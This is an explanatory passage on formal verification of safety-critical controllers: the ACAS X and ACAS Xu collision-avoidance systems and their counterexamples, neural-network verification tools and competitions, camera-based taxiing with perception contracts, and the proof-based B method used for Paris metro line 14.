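The proof for a ground robot depends on the robot being able to brake and wait. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so a collision avoidance system has to find a manoeuvre that keeps two moving aircraft apart, and sometimes there isn't one. Airliners already carry a system called TCAS. Engineers wrote and tuned its rules by hand over many years, and according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), nobody remembers the justification for some of the rules.

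The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small unmanned aircraft. The airliner version advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, advises turns.

### A table computed from probabilities

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that avoiding collisions is hard because sensors are noisy and pilots react differently. The designers of ACAS X therefore modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to what the two aircraft will do next, with or without an advisory. They gave a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. They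 also gave each advisory a small penalty, because it disturbs the pilot.

A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter. For each situation and each possible advisory, it averages the scores of the situations that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, and adds any penalty for the advisory itself. It selects the advisory with the best total. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an advisory. If a climb would cut the risk of collision from 0.3% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 3 points for staying silent and 2 for advising a climb, so the system advises a climb. If a climb would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.03%, the average penalty is 1 point for staying silent and 1.3 for advising a climb, so the system stays silent. The system follows the scoring its designers chose, which doesn't always favor the safest advice.

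The results go into a table with seven dimensions: the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the horizontal distance, the size and direction of the relative horizontal velocity, and the previous advisory. The designers chose 25 to 187 values for each, which makes 648,591,384,375 combinations. The system interpolates the scores for situations between these grid points.

### Where a climb is safe

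No system can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close when the encounter begins. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore derives a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory is certain to prevent a collision.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight at each other, closing at 800 feet a second. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. The proof assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest climb this allows takes about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the advice is safe if the two start at least 4,950 feet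 apart.

A pilot may also take 3 seconds to react, during which the model allows any vertical acceleration up to a third of g. In the worst case, the pilot dives first, so getting 100 feet above the starting height takes 17 seconds and the safe distance grows to about 14,150 feet.

In general, let r be the horizontal distance, c the closing speed and h the intruder's height relative to the aircraft's starting height. Let L(t) be the lowest height the aircraft can have after t seconds if the pilot follows the climb advisory. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t,

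|r − ct| > 500 or h < L(t) − 100.

Jeannin's team used the same logic as the ground-robot proofs to show that no collision can happen as long as every advisory meets its condition when ACAS X issues it. To compare the condition with the table, they needed a formula without the quantifier "at every time t". Automatic quantifier elimination would have taken too long, so they derived the formula by hand from the geometry and proved it equivalent to the condition. Checking a grid point then takes only a little arithmetic, even though the condition covers infinitely many flight paths.

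The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant velocity, so it can't turn, level off or respond to a collision avoidance system of its own, and that the pilot who receives the advice changes only the vertical speed.

### Where the table disagreed

The team checked every grid point in version 13 of the airliner table. With a 3-second reaction time, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the safety condition although a different advisory would have met it. With no delay, the share was 2.4%. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory met its condition, so not all of them were safe.

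Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, found about the same number of counterexamples under 16 combinations of reaction time and acceleration. But they say this check covered only the roughly 196 billion points with no previous advisory in force. The table's advice failed at between 7% and 8% of these points.

In one of the 2015 examples, the intruder is 4,000 feet away, 1,200 feet higher, and descending at 3,000 feet a minute. The other aircraft is climbing at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet a second. If neither pilot does anything, the climbing aircraft passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot follows it, the aircraft levels off after gaining another 155 feet, and the two aircraft pass 66 feet apart 22 seconds into the encounter. The main cause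 was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to improve.

Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because the safety condition assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. So in 2016 the team also used a weaker condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the collision. That left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

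The check doesn't cover the space between grid points. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 at one point and 0, 9 and 10 at the next. Halfway between them, A and C both score 5 and B scores 9, so the pilot gets B, even though it doesn't have the highest score at either point. The 2016 paper therefore describes the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

The assumption about the intruder is probably a bigger weakness. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real encounters. Their own proofs treat the encounter as a game.

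### From a table to 45 networks

The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, and reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulations. They need less than 3 megabytes.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network takes in the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies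 a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A tiny network shows how one can prove something about such a function. It has one input x and two neurons, and it outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to prove that the output never exceeds 2 when x is between −2 and 2. Each ReLU is either active, and passes its input through, or inactive, and outputs 0, so there are four cases. The output is x if only the first ReLU is active, and −x if only the second is. If both are active or both are inactive, x must be 0, so the output is also 0. In every case, the output is at most 2.

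Within each case the network is a linear function, which fast algorithms can check. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

### Why checking a network is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear property. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Here the proposed solution is an input, and checking it means running the network on it once.

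To show that the problem is as hard as any other in NP, Katz's team turned logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause is something like "p or q or not r". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can compute "not r" as 1 − r, and it can compute the clause "p or q or s" as

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − s),

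which is 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. Add up the results for all n clauses. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total n. Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so the full proof adds a few neurons that force each input to be very close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

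As with the heater, this is a statement about the worst case. It doesn't mean that the ACAS Xu networks are hard to check.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as separate unknowns whose values may violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five failed repairs. It also tracks the range of values each neuron can have. If a neuron's input is certain to be positive, its ReLU is active and does not need to be split. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

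Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied, taking just under 8 hours in total. Checking another property, about distant and slow intruders, took more than four and a half days for 41 networks and timed out on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, a fault that simulations had already suggested. On eight simple test questions, two of the best-known general-purpose solvers solved none within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in under three minutes.

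The proofs weren't completely rigorous, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz's team monitored the rounding errors but couldn't rule out a wrong answer.

### Why the aircraft could still collide

All these properties are about a single run of a network. Suppose a network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, and keeps alternating. Each advisory satisfies the rule that the network must advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. But a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees a second, so the aircraft's heading wobbles by 3 degrees and it flies almost straight into the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft.

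Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop under easy conditions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions can't be safe in the real world, where these easy cases also occur.

They searched backwards from the collisions. First they divided all the possible collisions into about 1.3 million small sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the height difference was changing. For each set they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory it was following. Then they ran the networks on those earlier states to check whether the networks would have given that advisory. They discarded the states where the networks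 wouldn't have, and stepped back another second from the rest. If no states are left, that set of collisions can't happen. If the search gets back to more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, it has found a complete path to a collision.

There are infinitely many earlier states, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on each one without analysing any ReLUs. The method works for a network of any size. When it found a collision, they replayed it on the original system without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they rounded more finely and searched again.

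The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks correctly advise a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the networks turn it back. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 degrees to 180, which is the same direction but a very different input for the networks.

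Random testing could easily have missed most of this. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran's simulations produced about one collision in every 21 million runs, while the developers' original evaluation of the system used 1.5 million runs.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system has no collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the networks without rounding, so an aircraft that relied on it would have to round its measurements in flight too. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft that approach each other at 2,400 feet a second can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone between checks, in under half a second. Bak and Tran say enlarging the sets slightly would fix this, but they didn't do it.

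### A million cells or a trillion

The obvious way to analyse a closed loop is to divide its states into cells and work out which cells can lead to which others. For two aircraft at the same height with fixed speeds, the states have three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading. Letting the two speeds and the height difference vary adds three more. With 100 cells per dimension, the grid has 10^6 cells in three dimensions and 10^12 in six. At a microsecond per cell, one pass over the grid takes a second in three dimensions and eleven and a half days in six.

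The designers of these systems have the same problem. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that computing the best advice on a grid works very well but is difficult to extend to more dimensions. Corteguera (2020), in *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy*, adds that this difficulty has forced designers to separate horizontal variables from vertical ones.

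Searching backwards is faster because most cells never lead to a collision. Bak and Tran compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of a simpler system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The forward analysis examined 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time. With the same speeds, the backward search needed 38,400 starting sets and finished in a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time.

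### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The ACAS X table averages over what the intruder might do. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does a similar calculation for the worst case. Let s(x) be the separation between the aircraft in state x, minus the minimum allowed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if our aircraft plays as well as possible and the intruder does its worst. In one-second steps it satisfies

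V(x) = min( s(x), max over our actions of min over the intruder's actions of V(next state) ).

If V(x) is positive, the aircraft can stay safe whatever the intruder does by taking the action that achieves the maximum. In continuous time, V satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation. The safety guarantee covers any manoeuvre within the intruder's physical limits, so it is much stronger than one that assumes the intruder flies straight.

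The standard way to solve the equation stores V on a grid, and it usually becomes impractical at around five or six dimensions. Some systems split into parts that hardly affect each other, and each part can then be solved on its own smaller grid. With 100 cells per dimension, two three-dimensional grids have 2 million cells in total, compared with a trillion for one six-dimensional grid. In 2021, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin proposed training a neural network to approximate V without a grid. The approximation may be wrong, so someone still has to verify it before relying on it.

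### Set propagation

Set propagation applies abstract interpretation to the closed loop. It follows a set of states forward in time as a single shape, and each new shape contains every state the system could reach from the previous one. A box in six dimensions takes only 12 numbers to describe, a lower and an upper limit for each dimension.

The new shape is usually too big, and the excess builds up. For example, if a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. If the method uses that box as the next starting set, the area doubles at every step. After eight steps it is 256 times too large, even though the real square is back where it started. Tools reduce this excess by using shapes that can tilt and bend. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and follow each separately, but the number of pieces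 can grow exponentially with the dimension, like the number of cells in a grid.

### Learned certificates

A barrier function is an invariant written as a formula. It assigns a number B(x) to each state so that B is at most 0 in every starting state, B is positive in every unsafe state, and no step of the system leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. For the robot driving at a wall, v²/(2b) − x meets these conditions, except in the boundary case where it equals exactly 0.

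A barrier function makes it unnecessary to follow the system through time, because the three conditions involve at most one step. But B is hard to find. Researchers now often train a neural network on sample states to be the barrier function, then use a verifier to check whether the conditions hold throughout the region. If the verifier finds a state where one fails, they add it to the training data and try again. For ReLU networks, checking the whole region means solving the NP-complete problem again. If the training never succeeds, the failure doesn't show whether the system is unsafe or the training was just bad.

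### The 2026 competitions

Two annual competitions track the progress of verification tools, and one of them, VNN-COMP, tests the tools on networks alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. This tool bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions, propagates these bounds through the network on a graphics processor, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The benchmarks include the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

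The questions about large networks are usually narrow, though. A typical one is whether any small change to a single image can alter the network's answer.

The organisers also had to account for rounding. Most proofs assume a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round them, and the results differ slightly between machines. In earlier years a counterexample counted even if it violated the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the opposite.

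ARCH-COMP has a category for closed loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems have at most 12 state variables. These are some of the results for three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach.

| System | State variables | Result |
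|---|---|---|
| spacecraft docking | 4 | no tool could prove or refute it |
| pole balanced on a cart | 4 | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | all three proved it in 3 to 7 seconds |
| quadrotor | 12 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| simple airplane | 12 | all three found a violation within 7 seconds |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of dimensions. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds has to pass through the network 500 times, and the errors accumulate. CORA's proof covers 40% of the intended range in each dimension, which is less than 3% of the volume.

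One benchmark is a simplified ACAS X with nine small networks. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder's height, descending, and must stay more than 100 feet above it for ten seconds. For a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved that the aircraft does so at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. No network could have passed at 28.5, because the aircraft sinks about another 37 feet even with the hardest pull-up the benchmark allows, and it starts at most 33 feet above the limit.

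Sasaki and colleagues report that verification tools solved almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. How a network is trained can affect verification time more than that speedup did. In one benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states.

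## An aircraft steered by a camera

The ACAS Xu networks take in five numbers, and the proofs about them assume those numbers are correct. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system, takes in a photograph and estimates how many metres an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and how many degrees its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

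The specification is easy to write. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and never to point more than 35 degrees away from it. The steering and motion are simple too. The hard part of modelling the environment is relating the aircraft's position to what the camera sees, because a proof has to cover every picture the camera might take when the aircraft is, say, 3 metres left of the line.

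Optics provides this link in principle, but using it would require describing every puddle, tyre mark and cloud, and the dirt on the lens. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers may not know all the factors that affect the picture, and concludes that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) confirms that there is still no established way to model the range of real images.

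Over-approximation doesn't help much here. TaxiNet's input has 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. A model that allows any combination of these numbers includes cases where the camera shows the left edge of the taxiway when the aircraft is at the right edge. The controller would then steer off the taxiway, so verification would reject any controller that relies on the camera.

### Robust to noise, and still off the taxiway

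The typical VNN-COMP question is whether a network is robust, meaning that a small change to an image cannot alter its answer. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes robustness as one of the most common properties in verification research. For TaxiNet, one could prove that the estimated position hardly changes when each pixel of a given photograph becomes up to 1% brighter or darker.

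A network that always outputs "on the centre line, heading straight" is perfectly robust to noise because its output never changes, but it would let a slightly misaligned aircraft roll off the taxiway.

Robustness proofs about an accurate network are more useful, but they cover only pictures that are nearly identical to the photographs someone chose. A shadow might darken a third of the pixels by 40%, which is far outside a limit of 1%. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, make this objection, with lighting and skid marks as their examples. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

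An aircraft can also stay on the taxiway even if its network isn't robust. As Hsieh and colleagues note, physical systems move smoothly, so they can often tolerate an occasional wrong estimate. An aircraft that moves at 5 metres a second and takes ten pictures a second travels half a metre, mostly forwards, before the next picture can correct the mistake.

Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend specifying what the whole system must do, without writing an exact specification for the network. The requirement that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centre line is clear, even though nobody can define a centre line in terms of pixel values. To prove that the aircraft meets this requirement, researchers need some substitute for the missing model of the camera.

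### A network that generates the pictures

Katz's team trained a second network to produce the images. The controller they verified uses a much smaller network than Boeing's and takes an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image as input.

They began with 10,000 flight-simulator pictures taken along one 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft at random positions and headings. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of competing networks. The generator produces a picture from a position, a heading and two extra numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The extra numbers account for differences between pictures taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Because the generator was too complicated for the verification tools, the team trained a simpler network to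 imitate it.

The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two form a single network with four numbers as input. Katz's team could then divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128) and follow the aircraft from cell to cell, as in the analyses of collision avoidance. For each cell, they allowed for every steering angle the network could produce, whatever the values of the two extra numbers.

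They proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

These results depend on the generator being able to produce whatever the camera will photograph. To test this, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest generated picture to each of the 10,000 real ones. Even in the worst case, the main difference was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the real pictures all came from the same 200 metres, so the test provides no evidence about rain or another airport. The team also narrowed the range of the extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed pictures near the limits. That was probably sensible, but it means the theorem covers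 an environment the team adjusted by hand.

The joined network is still used as a test problem. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 VNN-COMP benchmark for checking whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear model.

### A table of error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often each estimate occurs at each true position, so their analysis needs no pictures and the size of the network no longer matters.

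Here is a small version. Divide a taxiway into a left, a centre and a right strip. If the network's estimate is "left", the controller moves the aircraft one strip to the right, and if it is "right", one strip to the left. If it is "centre", the aircraft stays in its strip. In clear air, suppose tests give these rates:

| True strip | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
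| left | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| centre | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| right | 5% | 5% | 90% |

From the centre, the aircraft moves to a side strip with probability 0.1. From a side strip, it returns to the centre with probability 0.9, stays with probability 0.05 and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.05. Let c be the chance that it is in the centre and s the chance that it is in either side strip. Then

c(next) = 0.9c + 0.9s

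s(next) = 0.1c + 0.05s

and each step adds 0.05s to the chance that the aircraft has left. In fog, suppose every error rate doubles, so that the network is right only 80% of the time. The same calculation then uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in place of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. The aircraft starts in the centre.

| Steps | In the centre (clear) | In a side strip (clear) | Has left (clear) | Has left (fog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
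| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 88.7% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 9.2% | 4.2% | 15.6% |

Doubling the error rate makes the aircraft nearly four times as likely to leave within ten steps, because leaving takes two errors, one to get from the centre to a side strip and another to go off the edge.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But if low sun misleads the network in one picture, it will probably mislead it in the next. The same error table is compatible with an extreme case in which every error made in the centre repeats at the next step. Any error in the first nine steps would then take the aircraft off the taxiway, so the chance of leaving within ten steps would be 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%, even in clear air.

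The real table for TaxiNet has five bands of position and three of heading, and comes from 11,108 pictures that Boeing supplied. TaxiNet chose the right position band for 62% of them and the right heading band for 70%. It put the aircraft on the wrong side in only 8 of the 7,024 pictures taken off-centre. Its typical error was to place an off-centre aircraft in the middle band, as it did for 63% of the pictures taken between 1.6 and 4.8 metres to the left.

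The team put the table into a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process without the choices. A model checker computed the chance of an error over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured rates was much slower, and the team couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours. Even then, they treated errors that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, none of the 629 pictures taken furthest to the right led to an estimate on the left, but the true rate of that error could still be almost 0.5%.

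They also tested a runtime guard that rejects a picture if TaxiNet's internal values match patterns found in earlier mistakes. The system then takes another picture, and gives up after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy on those was 76%. The calculated chance of giving up was tiny, but the calculation again assumes that rejections are independent, and thick fog could spoil all ten pictures.

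The final probabilities therefore rest on the assumption that the pictures in operation are independent samples from the same mixture of conditions as the test pictures. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the mixture matters by splitting the TaxiNet pictures by brightness. Heading accuracy was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then computed the worst-case chance of an error over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting in the centre and pointing straight.

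| Light | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| one table for all the pictures | 30.7% |

The combined table overstates the system's danger in bright light by a factor of ten and greatly understates it in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for light that changes unpredictably. It requires a set of starting distributions from which a 20-step stretch in either kind of light has an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends in a distribution that is still in the set. The probability of an error within k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, in whatever order the light changes. For TaxiNet, the rule holds with ε = 0.306, which bounds the error probability over ten stretches at about 97%. This bound is valid but far too weak to justify certifying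 an aircraft.

### A contract for the estimates

A perception contract instead starts from how wrong the estimates can be before the aircraft is in danger. In the three-strip example, any estimate is harmless in the centre. In the left strip the only dangerous estimate is "right", and in the right strip it is "left". If the network never makes these two errors, the aircraft never leaves the three strips.

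Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each state x. It must meet two conditions for some safe region R:

- Correctness: from any state x in R, every estimate in M(x) leads to a next state in R.
- Conformance: for any state x in R, and in all the lighting and weather under consideration, the network's actual estimate is in M(x).

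Standard tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the aircraft's motion. The difficulties that images create affect only conformance, which researchers have so far tested but not proved.

Hsieh's team developed the approach for a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They computed the largest set of estimates, centred on the network's typical output, that would keep the vehicle safe, and measured how often the real estimates fell inside it. In some simulated conditions over 90% did, but in some positions the match was poor. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extended the method to an aircraft landing on a runway, modelled in 6 dimensions, and a drone flying through gates, modelled in 12. The extended method can also identify conditions that might break the contract, such as a low sun.

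Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used an algorithm to derive the weakest sufficient contract for TaxiNet, which forbids nothing unnecessarily. They consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet obeys such a contract, so they propose enforcing it with a runtime monitor. The monitor can't access the aircraft's true position, but it can use the sequence of estimates. In the three-strip example, an aircraft that starts in the centre moves to the right strip after the estimate "left". A second "left" would take it off the taxiway, so the monitor blocks that estimate, whatever the camera shows. The guarantee holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as modelled, and a gust of wind could make the monitor's tracking wrong.

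Miao and colleagues used contracts to work backwards from an estimate to the true states that could have produced it. Their system then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were real. They tested it on simulated cars following other vehicles, in weather that included rain and fog. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had been unsafe, and it lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to contracts that did not cover all of the network's errors, so a network can't be assumed to conform to its contract even in a simulator. Watson's team adds that when a network breaks its contract, this approach doesn't measure how dangerous the system has become.

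### Larger controllers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to improve the generated pictures. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, verified controllers that use images of 96 × 96 pixels, 72 times as many pixels as Katz's team used. They removed the generator's extra numbers, so it produces only one picture for each state. They also trained it to produce pictures that make the controller act as it would on the real ones, which matters more for the proof than whether the background looks right. The resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times as tight as with a GAN.

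A real camera doesn't take the same picture every time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that modeling one picture per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. Their generator has extra variables with a physical meaning, such as the lighting, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers. It reproduces simulated pictures better than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

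Their main test involves a car that must use 32 × 32 pixel images to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. An earlier method by Feiyang Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided for grey images from a GAN.

| Generated images | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey, from the earlier GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
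| colour, from the new generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller. In the benchmark's equations, full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so in about 32% of the starting states the car is already too close to stop.

Nearly all of the undecided colour cells were ones that Akinwande and colleagues hadn't yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera, and they have trained and tested it only on simulated pictures.

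The design of the network that reads the pictures also affects how much can be verified with a given amount of computing. For the colour images, Akinwande's team replaced the benchmark's original attention-based network with a smaller convolutional one. With about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe using the convolutional network and 10 using the original. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average error of 38 centimetres in estimating the distance, compared with 17 for the original.

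## Vehicles among other drivers

Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, a kind of refinement. They wrote a specification in logic and set theory, then rewrote it step by step, with a proof at each step, until it contained only instructions a computer can carry out. The result was over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020).

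According to the same paper, nobody found a bug in this software after the proof was complete, either in testing or in more than twenty years of operation. Employees of CLEARSY, which develops the main B tool, wrote the paper, but the method has also spread well beyond the company. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, reports that around 100 metro lines use a train-control product from Alstom whose developers generate code with B. The line 14 software was still in service after the line's recent extension, according to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). The labour of proving the software correct also seems manageable. In one B project of about 100,000 lines, the tools automatically proved 83% of the 23,000 statements that needed proof, and people guided the proofs of the rest.

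The software also relies on facts about the track, such as where the signals and switches are. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) explains that the line 14 engineers kept these data in the same B project as the software, while later projects separated the two so that changing the data doesn't require recompiling the program. Checking the data for a large network can be very laborious, but the list is finite, and someone can walk through the tunnel and compare it with the track.

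The tunnel fits the model largely because people built it to. Walls and platform doors keep other traffic and most passengers off the track. If a proof depends on nothing crossing the line, the engineers can put up a barrier, but a carmaker can't put up barriers throughout a city.

### Finding out what to assume

Seshia and colleagues use rush-hour city traffic as their example of the opposite extreme, and doubt that anyone could list all the variables a model of it would need. A designer who includes cars, cyclists and traffic lights may forget the police officer who waves traffic through a red light. Leaving out a variable is worse than not knowing its value. The designer of the water tank could allow for uncertainty about the pump by widening an interval, but this only works for variables that are already in the model.

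One proposed method, introspective environment modelling, starts from a requirement, such as that a car keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. An algorithm works out which assumptions about the surroundings would be enough to guarantee this, and the car checks them as it drives. Besides distances, the car may have to track things like the speeds of nearby vehicles, whether a human is driving each one, and what that human seems to intend.

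Ideally, the assumptions would be as weak as possible, so that they hold in most situations, but the car must also be able to check them. For example, no sensor can confirm the fairly weak assumption that nobody will step out from behind a van in the next two seconds. The car can easily check that there is no van near the kerb, but this assumption is much stronger and is false on many streets. Seshia and colleagues say that finding checkable assumptions has worked so far in simple cases.

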